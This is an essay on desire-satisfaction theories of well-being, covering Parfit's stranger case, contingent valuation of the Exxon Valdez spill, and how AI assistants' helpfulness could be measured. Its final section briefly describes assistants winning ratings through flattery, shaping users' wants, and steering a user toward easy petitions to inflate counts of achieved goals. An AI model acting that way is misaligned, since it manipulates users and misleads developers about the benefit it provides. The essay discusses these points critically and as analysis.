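Lukas says the example is flawed because nobody has only two desires. The man presumably has reasons for changing his mind. Suppose he wants to live near his family with strength 8 and in a cooler climate with strength 4. Living in Florida then gives him 10 − 1 − 8 − 4 = −3, and living elsewhere gives him 3. Lukas also distinguishes the rest of the man's life from his life as a whole. Only his present and future desires affect how well the rest goes, but his old desire still counts towards how well his whole life goes.

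But an old desire can be stronger than all the new ones combined. Lukas considers Brandt's example of a sceptic who wants for most of his life to die without a priest, and then asks for one on his deathbed. Lukas accepts that if the earlier desire was strong enough, refusing the priest would make the man's life better overall. He adds that refusing would be cruel and would make the man's last moments worse. These points may explain why we should call the priest, but it is still hard to believe that refusing would be better for the man in any way.

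Even if the concurrence requirement handles these cases correctly, it excludes only some remote desires. It excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery in Lukas's version, where Parfit soon forgets him, but not in the version where Parfit keeps wanting him to recover. It also doesn't exclude a desire that the number of atoms be prime, since the number can be prime while the person has the desire.

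According to Lukas, the requirement also excludes desires that do matter. He imagines learning that Soviet soldiers abducted his grandfather's sister during the Second World War, and wanting it to be true that they didn't torture or kill her. He also imagines suspecting that someone rigged a ping-pong tournament he won at school, and hoping it was fair. These events were over before he formed the desires. A defender might reply that it is true *now* that the tournament was fair, so the desire and its object overlap. But Lukas points out that it may equally be true now that the stranger will recover one day. The requirement therefore can't exclude the desire about the stranger without also excluding the one about the tournament.

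### When would Parfit have benefited?

Anyone who says that people can benefit from desires satisfied after they forget them or die has to say when they benefit. In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, Dorsey (2011) argues that people benefit while they have the desire, whenever it is satisfied. If Parfit's desire counts, the recovery made his life go better during the month when he wanted it. Dorsey leaves open which desires count, so his view of timing doesn't imply that Parfit benefits, but it does imply that forgetting the desire or dying is no reason to deny that he does.

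Dorsey argues that desire theorists already allow people to benefit from things they never experience. He asks why it should matter when a desire is satisfied if the person never experiences its satisfaction. Forrester starts from a similar thought but concludes that people don't benefit from getting what they want if they never know about it. Suppose you can give a friend what she wants either while she wants it or after she has stopped, and she will never know. Forrester thinks you have no reason to prefer one time to the other, since she gains nothing at either. The father who dies an hour before or after his daughter's recovery fits both arguments. His case suggests that timing makes no difference when people are unaware, but it doesn't show whether an unknown recovery always benefits them or never does.

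Dorsey thinks a satisfied desire benefits people more the longer they hold the desire. He considers a man who wants, from age 30, not to get Alzheimer's disease, and who dies at 80. The man gets the disease at 50 in one life and at 79 in another, and in both lives the desire ends when the disease begins. The frustrated desire therefore makes 20 years worse in the first life and 49 in the second. Dorsey accepts that the second life is worse in this one respect, but he expects getting the disease earlier to be worse overall because it would frustrate many other desires.

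This makes remote desires harder to dismiss as trivial. Suppose Barrett's man spends forty years wanting the stranger to recover, with strength 4, and we count the desire once a year. His total then rises by 160 if the stranger recovers and falls by 160 if the stranger dies. Much less would be at stake for Parfit if he hoped for only a month. It is reasonable to think that a lifelong hope matters more than a passing one, but less plausible that a stranger's fate could make so much difference to how well someone's life goes if he never learns of it.

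Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, objects that Dorsey's view allows people to benefit before they get what they want. Donald Bruckner, who defends a view like Dorsey's in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, compares this to a shooting that turns out to be a killing when the victim dies later. Choo replies with the example of Eve, who wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will be. If her desire is satisfied in 2025 because her pregnancy is already a fact about the future, then we could also say it was satisfied in 1999, when both the desire and the pregnancy were facts about the future. Dorsey has a fair answer. He thinks nothing can be good for people at a time when they don't care about it, and Eve didn't care about the pregnancy in 1999.

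Choo accepts that last principle but adds that people can't benefit until every condition for the benefit has been met. So Parfit can't benefit while he wants the recovery, because it hasn't happened yet, and he can't benefit once it happens, because he no longer wants it. Choo concludes that he never benefits, and makes the same argument about events after death. Choo and Heathwood both say that any reason to respect a dead person's wishes about burial must be something other than that person's well-being.

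Choo treats desires about the past differently. Helen, at fifty, hopes that she sang well at university, although she didn't care about it then. If she did sing well, Choo thinks she benefits now, even if she never finds out. But suppose Parfit forgets the stranger, who recovers. Years later, Parfit remembers him and hopes that he recovered. On Choo's view of timing, Parfit benefits when he forms that hope, and so does anyone who hopes that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, if it was. A rule about timing therefore excludes some remote desires but lets in others that seem at least as remote.

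Choo mentions showing people the case of Helen and one about a man called Gary, who ends up living in Japan after losing his wish to live there. Many, though not all, agreed that Helen benefits and Gary doesn't, at least among those sympathetic to desire theories. This check was informal and both desires are about the person's own life, so we can learn little about remote desires from the answers. A survey about the stranger would have to vary separately whether Parfit hears of the recovery, whether he still wants it and whose recovery it is. It would also have to ask whether he is better off, since people might say he is happier for a different reason.

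The views about knowledge and timing give these verdicts on whether Parfit benefits, if his desire is of a kind that counts:

| What happens | Heathwood | Forrester | Concurrence alone | Dorsey | Choo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He forgets, and never hears | no | no | no | yes | no |
| He still wants the recovery, but never hears | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| He still wants it, and hears | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
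| He still wants it, and hears a false report | yes | no | no | no | no |
| He dies before the recovery | no | no | no | yes | no |
| He begins to hope only after the recovery, and never hears | no | no | no | yes | yes |

All five agree that Parfit benefits if he still wants the recovery and hears of it, but Barrett sees no benefit in that version. None of the answers would change if the patient were Parfit's daughter. Anyone who thinks her recovery would benefit him more than the recovery of a stranger, when he wants both equally, needs something besides knowledge and timing to explain the difference.

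## Preferences about distant things in public policy

Governments face a version of the question about Parfit's stranger when they decide whether to build a road or protect a coast. Economists who advise them often use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the most that each person would pay for a project and compares the total with its cost. Analysts use the amount someone would pay to measure the strength of their desire, and usually don't ask what the desire is about. Suppose Ana would pay $40 to keep a hospital open in a distant town because the sick man she once met lives there. An analyst may record this as a $40 benefit to Ana, as if she were one of the patients.

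The unrestricted theory also treats the hospital's survival as good for Ana. But a government has to consider more than whether she benefits. It might have reason to listen to her even if she gains nothing, and to ignore some people's preferences even if satisfying them would make those people better off.

### When every choice looks self-interested

If Ana pays the $40, she seems to prefer having paid to not having paid. An economist who treats choices as a measure of welfare will conclude that paying made her better off. Sen (1977) criticises this way of thinking in *Rational Fools*. He traces it to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Sen objects that economists have made this true by definition. If a person's "utility" is whatever their consistent choices maximise, then a miser and a saint both maximise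 their own utility, and nothing either of them does could show otherwise. Overvold similarly objected that the desire theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

Sen replaces the single idea of preference with a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, you have sympathy for the victim. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Acting on a commitment can mean knowingly choosing what is worse for yourself. Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that people may be balancing several things when they choose, and that their own welfare may be only one of them.

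Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed and says that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen. Sen thinks this reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, meaning that he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it only out of politeness. His choice would have been the same in both cases, so an economist who looked only at choices couldn't tell whether he had lost anything.

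Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because other people's pleasure pleases the person who acts. Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that altruism can go with either sympathy or commitment. So we can't tell whether Ana benefits from the $40 just from knowing that she paid it for someone else's good. Parfit's wish for the stranger isn't clearly a case of either sympathy or commitment. Parfit would be glad to hear of the recovery, but he never does, and he makes no sacrifice for the stranger.

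Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, who wrote a standard book on using surveys to value the environment, reject the idea that ethical choices must involve a loss. In a passage from that book quoted by Hart and Latacz-Lohmann, they argue that people who make such choices get utility from living up to social norms they have internalised, so their motives are self-interested. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann call this view "definitional egoism" and regard it as a cornerstone of the survey method.

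Mitchell and Carson may be right that people often feel better for having done what they think is right, but the feeling may be worth less to them than they paid. Someone might give $100 to famine relief and get a glow of satisfaction for which they would have paid at most $5. Anyone who says that the donor must have received $100 worth of utility because they paid $100 is going back to the definition that Sen was criticising.

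### Leaving some preferences out

In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided preferences into personal ones, for goods and opportunities for oneself, and external ones, about what other people should have. He thought a utilitarian government should count only the personal ones. In his example, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 400 residents want to swim, 500 want to see plays, and 200 want the pool only for the swimmers' sake. The theatre wins by 500 to 400 if we count only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 600 to 500 if we count them all. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and their admirers'.

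H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that no one is counted twice. Each swimmer has one preference and so does each admirer, and leaving out the admirers gives them no say. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin was mainly worried about equality. If many citizens want a minority to have less because they think its members deserve less, a government that counts this preference will give the minority less because other people despise them. Dworkin would exclude a bigot's preference even if seeing the minority suffer would delight the bigot. His restriction is about what a government may take into account, whereas Parfit and Overvold were asking what benefits a person.

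Economists have a separate argument about double counting, which applies when people care about others' welfare as those others see it. Suppose a park would cost $100. Ben would use it and pay up to $80. Ines would never use it, but she is fond of Ben and would pay $30 for him to have it free. Adding the two amounts gives $110, which wrongly suggests that the park is worth building. If Ines pays $20 and Ben pays $80, Ben gains nothing overall and Ines has wasted her money. If she pays $30 and he pays $70, he is only $10 ahead, and she could have just given him $10. However they split the bill, at least one of them loses. An analyst who counts Ines's pleasure in Ben's benefits must also count her dislike of his costs. With both counted, her concern gives no reason to build a park that isn't worth its cost to Ben.

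This argument doesn't apply if Ines cares about something other than Ben's welfare as he sees it. She might want him to get more exercise, whatever he thinks about it, or she might want the land to remain a home for herons. Analysts haven't already counted the park's value to the herons, so including this last wish would not count anything twice. The only reason to leave it out would be that the herons' survival does Ines no good.

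The legal scholars Adler and Posner give a similar reason in *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They call a preference "distorted" if satisfying it does not improve the person's well-being. The distorted preferences that matter here are disinterested ones, which people hold for moral reasons and not for their own benefit. Adler and Posner also include preferences that are uninformed, that people have adapted to poor circumstances, or that are for objectively bad things. They want government agencies to correct for all of these, for example by working out what people would want if they knew more.

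*Regulatory tool*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of Adler and Posner's later book, describes someone who is unlikely ever to visit Alaska but wants its coast to stay pristine. On Adler and Posner's approach, this wish might get less weight than an Alaskan's desire for a job in the oil industry. The reviewer adds that an environmentalist might rank the two the other way round. But Adler and Posner don't think well-being is the only thing that matters, so they can leave the wish out of the cost-benefit analysis and still think the government should protect the coast, for a reason that doesn't depend on how much anyone would pay.

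Their proposal requires agencies to know which preferences improve people's lives when satisfied, and desire theorists have been unable to agree on that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in work with Michael McPherson, tries to avoid the dispute. He holds that preferences are only evidence about welfare, and that getting what you prefer is not in itself good for you. Preferences are good evidence when people are thinking of their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. If you choose the shoes that fit you best, an economist can infer that those shoes are better for you without having a theory of well-being. But your vote for a tax to protect sea otters is poor evidence about your welfare, because you weren't thinking about your welfare when you voted.

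So Hausman doesn't have to claim that nobody benefits from the otters' survival. A devoted parent may be better off if a child recovers, even though the parent's wish for the recovery isn't evidence of this. This is an advantage over theories that have to settle, for every desire, whether satisfying it benefits the person. The disadvantage is that economists would have much less evidence about welfare than they thought, because few preferences are wholly self-interested. People choose houses, jobs and holidays partly for their families, for example. An economist would have to estimate how much of each choice was about the person's own interests, just as Barrett has to ask how much of the father's desire was for his own sake.

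### What Americans would pay to protect Prince William Sound

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska sued Exxon and wanted to know how much the American public had lost. The economists Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden estimated that the lost days of recreation in the Sound were worth about $4 million. But the spill also upset many people who would never go there. Economists call the amount people would pay to keep something in existence, apart from any use they make of it, its existence value. This is part of a broader category called passive use value.

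Passive use doesn't show in people's behaviour, since someone can value a distant coast without buying a ticket to it. Economists therefore ask people directly what they would pay, a method known as contingent valuation. Mitchell and Carson led the study that Alaska commissioned, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992). In early 1991, interviewers began visiting a random sample of households across the United States. They completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 per cent. The sample happened to include no Alaskan households. Fewer than 10 per cent of the households had ever visited Alaska and fewer than 2 per cent had visited the Sound, though a third of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that someone in their household would visit Alaska one day.

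The interviewers showed each person maps and photographs and described the damage in cautious terms. The oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but it had not threatened any species with extinction, and scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. Without a new programme, a similar spill would almost certainly happen within ten years. The programme would provide two Coast Guard ships to escort each tanker through the Sound. Oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay the rest through a single addition to its federal taxes. The interviewer named an amount and asked, "would you vote for the program or against it?" Different people heard different amounts:

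| Cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Interviewers then asked people who had voted for the programme about a higher amount, and everyone else about a lower one. From both answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $31. Multiplying this by the country's English-speaking households, of which there were about 90.8 million, gave a total of $2.8 billion.

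The median is the price at which half of households would vote for the programme. The mean loss is higher because some households would pay far more than $31. The published account of the study, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), puts the median at $30 and the mean at $97. The mean depends heavily on assumptions about the few people who would pay the most. A very cautious estimate of the mean, $53.60, gives a total of $4.87 billion, and another statistical model gives $7.19 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, after spending more than $2 billion on cleanup and restoration.

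### A loss or a judgement

Carson and colleagues designed the survey to approximate, in money, the utility that respondents lost because of the spill. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* reports that economists generally count losses to people who don't use a place the same way as losses to people who do. In 1989 a federal court also held that the public could recover damages for lost passive use.

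The survey results fit this view fairly well. People who expected the next spill to be worse than the first would pay more to prevent it, and those who expected no damage would pay much less. Richer people and those who thought they might visit Alaska would also pay more. But most of these patterns would also appear if people were judging what the country ought to protect. People can reasonably think that preventing a larger disaster is worth more, and those with more money can afford to give more to any cause they support.

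The economists Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, doubt that such answers measure what respondents themselves stand to lose. They suggest that people may be saying what they think would be good for the country, or expressing general support for the environment. They rely especially on the "embedding effect", in which people give similar amounts for things that should be worth different amounts to them. Someone might say $30 for one bay and also $30 for ten, which makes more sense as support for a cause than as a report of a loss. Hanemann (1994), who worked on the Alaskan survey, defends the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* against the charge that its results conflict with economic theory. Carson and colleagues cite the higher payments for preventing worse damage as evidence that their respondents were paying attention to what they would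 get.

Some answers in the Alaskan survey suggest that respondents were making a judgement. When interviewers asked supporters why they would pay, over two-thirds named things in the Sound that they wanted to protect, such as birds, sea otters and beaches. About a third of those who voted against the plan at both amounts said that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. That is an opinion about fairness, which a person could hold regardless of how badly the spill had affected them. Carson and colleagues treat such protests as interference with the measurement, and removing their effect raises the median from $30 to $37. But if the survey was a kind of referendum, the protests should count as part of the result.

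Since the public owned the Sound, the right question in theory was how much money people would accept to put up with the damage. Carson and colleagues didn't ask it because respondents tend to find such questions implausible, partly because they don't think a public resource is theirs to sell. The rules on damages also require the government to spend the money on restoring the area or acquiring similar resources, so no household received $31. This is what we would expect if people thought that Exxon owed something to the Sound. But it also fits the view that people suffered a personal loss, since restoring the coast may be the best way to compensate those who care about it.

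Many respondents probably had both kinds of reason. Suppose a woman in Ohio would pay $10 to avoid the distress of seeing more dead otters on the news and another $50 because she thinks the coast deserves protection. On the unrestricted theory, her loss could be the full $60. Adler and Posner would count only the $10, and Daniel Hausman would say that we can learn little about her welfare from her answer until we know how it divides. The survey measured only the total, so the $2.8 billion is reasonable evidence of what Americans were willing to pay to prevent another spill, but not of how much worse the first one had made their lives.

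A court that awards damages for a loss needs the second figure. A government deciding whether to pay for escort ships may need only the first, if it thinks that citizens' considered judgements should guide it. Even for that purpose, the economist Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, would give the survey results no weight until economists solve the method's long-standing problems. He thinks respondents often invent their answers on the spot, and he would rather leave the choice to Congress or to trustees who work out what restoration requires. A panel that the US government convened after the spill, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, was more favourable. It concluded in 1993 that surveys can provide useful information about lost passive use if they follow strict guidelines. The Alaskan survey had already met most of these guidelines.

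Economists also disagree about the "warm glow" that people get from contributing to a good cause. Bishop (2018) argues that valuation studies should count it. The glow benefits the person who feels it, as even a hedonist would agree. But it comes from giving, so people could feel it even if the escort ships never prevented a spill. It therefore can't show that the otters' survival is good for someone in Ohio.

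Official guidance still allows for existence value. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* includes a chapter on contingent valuation, and in 2025 the US government reinstated its 2003 instructions for analysing regulations, Circular A-4, which recognise existence value as a benefit. Under the circular, analysts don't need to measure general concern for other people's welfare, because it should add equally to costs and benefits, as with Ines and Ben. They do need to consider concern for a particular aspect of other people's lives. An analyst following the circular would leave out Ines's wish for Ben to be better off but could count her wish for the herons to survive, without having to decide whether their survival would do her any good.

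## When an AI assistant achieves a user's goal

Companies that develop AI assistants can count how many of their users' requests succeed and ask users how satisfied they are, but these figures may not measure how much good an assistant does its users. Some requests are for help with goals that concern strangers, and desire theorists disagree about whether achieving such a goal does the user any good. An economist can similarly record what a woman in Ohio would pay to protect a distant coast without finding out whether she gains anything from its protection.

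### Three meanings of "helpful"

People call an assistant helpful when it does what the user asked, makes the user's life go better, or does good for someone else. If someone who is trying to give up gambling asks for a list of betting sites, an assistant that supplies it does what the user asked but probably makes the user worse off. If someone asks for help translating a leaflet for refugees, the assistant may do the refugees a lot of good. Whether it also benefits the user depends on whether a desire about refugees counts toward the user's own well-being.

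OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Empowering them mainly means doing what they ask, sensibly interpreted. For example, someone who says "clean up my desktop" doesn't want the assistant to delete all the files.

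On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

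What matters to people includes more than their own well-being. The stranger's recovery matters to Parfit even if it does nothing for him, so a model could be faithful to a user in OpenAI's sense without benefiting the user at all. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI presents the five values as a way to handle the tensions between individual and social benefit and between immediate instructions and long-term goals. The problem of remote desires is different from both. An instruction to give money to strangers may fit the giver's long-term goals perfectly, and we can still ask whether achieving those goals benefits the giver.

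In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously, because the company would then be deciding moral questions on everyone's behalf. An OpenAI model should therefore help with a famine appeal because a user asks, not because it has worked out that famine relief would do the most good.

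Anthropic's wording is closer to well-being. Its summary of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains "genuinely helpful" as "benefiting the operators and users they interact with", where operators are the businesses that build products with Claude. Read strictly, this would mean that Claude isn't being helpful when it helps someone make a gift that does the giver no good. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this reading, because the constitution lists respect for users' autonomy separately from concern for their long-term flourishing. It recognises a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". My money is within my purview even if the people I give it to are not part of my life, so my right to give it away doesn't depend on whether I benefit. Neither the definition of helpfulness nor the passage on autonomy specifies which of a user's goals are good for the user.

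In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) examine the view that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The view doesn't limit what the preferences can be about, so it includes remote ones. But it is a view about what the system should do, so someone could accept it and still deny that every satisfied preference benefits the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject it for other reasons, including that preferences can change and can be antisocial.

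In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) devote a chapter to aligning assistants with their users' well-being. They treat as an open problem what role users' preferences should play, which conception of well-being to adopt, and what data could measure it indirectly. The question about remote desires is part of that problem, but their outline of the problem doesn't single it out.

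### Four requests

Suppose Miriam, a linguist in her sixties, asks an assistant for help with four things, and all of them succeed.

A user wants to give $300 anonymously to pay for cataract operations in a country she has never visited. She asks the assistant to choose a charity and make sure the charity never writes to her. Her donation restores several people's sight. She warmly wanted this for their sake, but she never learns that it happened.

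She also wants to petition against logging in a forest on another continent. She will never see the forest, and she wants it to survive, though not for anyone's sake in particular. She and the assistant spend an afternoon working on the petition. It helps persuade the government, and she reads about the decision in the news.

Next, she applies for a grant to finish a dictionary of her grandparents' language, which she has been compiling for thirty years. She wants to finish it mostly for her own sake. She wins the grant and finishes the dictionary two years later.

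Finally, she asks for help running a campaign to replace the lead pipes in a town where she once taught. She wants the town's children to have clean water, mostly for their sake. The campaign takes a year of late nights, and she permanently damages her health by missing appointments with her cardiologist. But the town gets its new pipes, and she attends the ceremony.

The table shows whether each outcome benefits her in itself, ignoring what it cost her and any pleasure she took in it.

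| | Operations | Forest | Dictionary | Clean water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted theory | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Parfit's Success Theory | no | no | yes | no |
| Overvold's condition | no | no | yes | no |
| Keller and Portmore on achievement | very little | very little | a lot | a lot |
| Barrett | no | no | mostly | slightly |
| Forrester's awareness requirement alone | no | yes | yes | yes |

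According to every theory in the table, finishing the dictionary makes Miriam's life go better, but winning the grant does not in itself, because she wanted the money only as a means. If she had won the grant and then lost her notes in a fire, the assistant would have completed its task without giving her anything she wanted for its own sake.

Small changes to the facts would reverse many of the other answers. If Miriam asked for a report on the operations, she would satisfy Forrester's requirement. If she had raised money for eye surgery every weekend for twenty years, the operations would be one of her achievements. And if she had grown up beside the forest, she might want it to survive partly for her own sake. So an assistant can't tell from the words of a request whether the user will benefit. It would need to know why Miriam wants the outcome, how much effort she has put into it and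 whether she will hear what happened.

An assistant can sometimes change these facts. If Miriam had wanted to hear about the operations, a brief message that they had gone well would count in her favour on Forrester's view. On Yu's view, it would satisfy her desire to know. On Heathwood's belief-based theory, a false message would do just as well unless she found out, so an assistant would need some other reason to tell her the truth.

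### Doing the work for her

An assistant that does more of the work may leave the user with less of an achievement. Suppose Miriam's dictionary needs ten thousand more entries and an assistant could write them all in a night. If she only wants the dictionary to exist, it makes little difference to her who writes them. But she may want to finish it herself, and the assistant would frustrate that desire by finishing it for her. On Keller's view, the assistant's work adds nothing to the value of her achievement, because only her own productive effort counts.

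For the pipes, by contrast, the assistant should write the letters if it can, while Miriam sees her cardiologist. She doesn't want to spend her nights writing to officials, and the children need clean water no matter how little of the work she does.

Under the October 2026 Spec, 日本時事新聞 reports, when a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to develop, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together. Miriam's dictionary isn't quite a matter of skill, since she already knows how to write an entry. But offering her the same choice would let her say whether she just wants the dictionary finished or wants to finish it herself.

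### When helping has a cost

Clean water for the children may benefit Miriam in itself, but the campaign also damages her health. Suppose she wants the children to have clean water with strength 40, of which 10 is for her own sake, and wants to keep her health with strength 30. If she stays out, she keeps her health and the town keeps its lead pipes. If she campaigns, she loses her health whether she wins or not. The figures below are her average totals for different chances of winning:

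| What counts | Stays out | Campaigns, 50% chance | Campaigns, 80% chance | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she wants | −10 | −30 | −6 | 10 |
| What she wants for her own sake | 20 | −30 | −24 | −20 |
| Only her health | 30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |

On the unrestricted theory, campaigning is better for her if her chance of winning is above 75 per cent. An assistant that raised her chance from 50 to 80 per cent would change the campaign from bad for her to slightly good for her. On Barrett's theory, campaigning is worse for her even if she is certain to win. The last row shows what follows from Parfit's and Overvold's restrictions if she has no further wish to be a successful campaigner. In that case, raising her chance of winning helps the children a lot without benefiting her.

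Whether the assistant is benefiting Miriam or helping her to make a sacrifice depends on a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. The assistant can still be useful without settling it. If it takes over enough of the night work for her to keep her health, campaigning with even odds gives her 30 in every row, which is better than staying out in the first two rows and no worse in the last. Reducing what a user has to give up for a goal is good for them on all of these theories, while making the goal more likely to succeed is good for them on only some.

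### Completed tasks and high ratings

If Miriam gives the assistant's work five stars each time, its developer would record four completed tasks and a perfect average rating. But on Barrett's theory, two of the four outcomes did not in themselves benefit her, and the campaign left her worse off overall.

Even if the unrestricted theory is true, the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of benefit to the user. It gives a petition that took an afternoon the same weight as the work of thirty years. It also includes tasks that were only means to something else, and leaves out desires that were frustrated along the way. An assistant might even spend months arranging something the user no longer wants, and this would still count as a completed task. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, under the October Spec, models should not treat a single request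 as a lasting preference, which gives some protection against this.

A completed task is still some evidence that the user benefited, as Daniel Hausman thinks preferences are evidence of what benefits people. The evidence is fairly good when someone asks for help with a tax return or a sore knee. It is weakest for requests like the gift and the petition, where Miriam wasn't thinking of her own interests.

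Ratings have a different weakness, because they mostly record how pleased someone is when asked. On Heathwood's theory, that pleasure is close to what matters, so a rating could be a fair measure of benefit at that moment. But Miriam would give the same rating if the assistant had wrongly told her that the forest was safe, and a rating at the ceremony for the new pipes wouldn't reflect the later effects on her heart. An assistant can also get good ratings through flattery, a chatbot habit that Constantin says has drawn growing criticism.

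Developers could instead follow users for a year, comparing the health, friendships and life satisfaction of people who had an assistant with those of similar people who didn't. This would probably detect the harm to Miriam's heart. But it wouldn't detect any benefit to her from the cataract operations, because she never learns of them and they change nothing in her life. Anyone who treats such a survey as a complete measure of well-being is therefore assuming that unknown successes don't count. An unrestricted theorist would have to trace the patients and add their recovered sight to Miriam's total, which would look odd in a company's report on its users' well-being. Gabriel and colleagues identify the choice of data as a challenge, and that choice is partly one between theories of well-being.

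Another problem with any measure based on what users want is that assistants can influence those wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. If alignment means only satisfying people's expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping their wants.

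Rewarding an assistant for achieved goals is easier to exploit when the goals are remote. Suppose such an assistant encourages Miriam to put her dictionary aside and support twenty petitions that are about to succeed anyway. Her list of achieved goals grows quickly, and on the unrestricted theory her well-being does too, if she comes to care about each petition and the dictionary doesn't matter too much to her. This is like Hemmerich's case of Gertrude, who collects desires that are already satisfied, except that here a company profits from each new desire.

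### Goals worth helping with anyway

If the cataract operations don't benefit Miriam, it doesn't follow that the assistant should have put less effort into arranging them, because several people can see again. The operations would be just as valuable if the unrestricted theory were true and Miriam had gained something too.

We can test whether the user's own benefit should matter at all to the decision to help by comparing three remote goals. Miriam wants to restore strangers' sight, a second user wants to find out whether Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, and a third wants to get a family he has never met evicted because he dislikes their religion. Barrett's theory can treat all three alike, if none of these people wants the thing for their own sake. Yet an assistant should obviously help Miriam and refuse to help with the eviction, because her goal benefits other people and the eviction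 harms them. It should also help with the Napoleon question, because the user has asked, it does no harm and people are entitled to their curiosity.

The question of who benefits matters when the user would have to make a significant sacrifice. Suppose Miriam can barely heat her home and asks whether giving away the $300 would be good for her. An honest assistant would tell her that she might enjoy giving, that she would be colder, and that the gift would mainly benefit other people. She may well decide to give anyway. Persuading her by promising that generosity always benefits the giver would mislead her.

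The same care applies to a developer's claims about its product. A company whose assistant helps people give more to charity can truthfully say that it has done a lot of good. But the size of the donations is poor evidence that the company has improved its users' own lives.

### Should an assistant judge a user's goals?

Some readers will object that an assistant should not ask whether Miriam's goals are good for her. She asked for help with a petition, not for an opinion on for whose sake she was writing it. The assistant could easily be wrong about her motives, and even philosophers who knew them all would disagree about whether her goals were good for her. It might also have to search her past conversations for clues, and Cornelißen notes that under the October Spec, models should not use personal context merely because they have it.

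OpenAI raises a version of this objection in its new Model Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The company warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own and risks paternalism. It adds that a model also fails people if it only follows instructions literally or only seeks their immediate approval. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and can raise these considerations, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the user's actual decision.

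The objection is right about the petition. Sorting that goal would serve no purpose, since Miriam loses only an afternoon and the assistant should help whatever the answer is. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec also says models should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Telling a donor that her gift won't improve her own life would be such a lecture, and might discourage a generous act for no reason.

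Despite this objection, developers still have to ask which goals benefit users if they want to know whether their products improve people's lives. They can do so without giving the assistant any right to refuse. The objection also doesn't show that the assistant should ignore the damage to Miriam's health.

One of the Spec's examples, as described by 日本時事新聞, suggests how an assistant might make it harder to act on an impulse. A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing as violations. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

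Suppose Miriam told the assistant in spring to protect her cardiology appointments, and in autumn she tells it to clear her calendar for the campaign. The assistant can ask whether she means to cancel the appointments too. It is comparing two things she said she wanted, so it doesn't have to decide whether clean water for the children would benefit her. If she says yes, it should cancel them. Cornelißen reports that, under the Spec, preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

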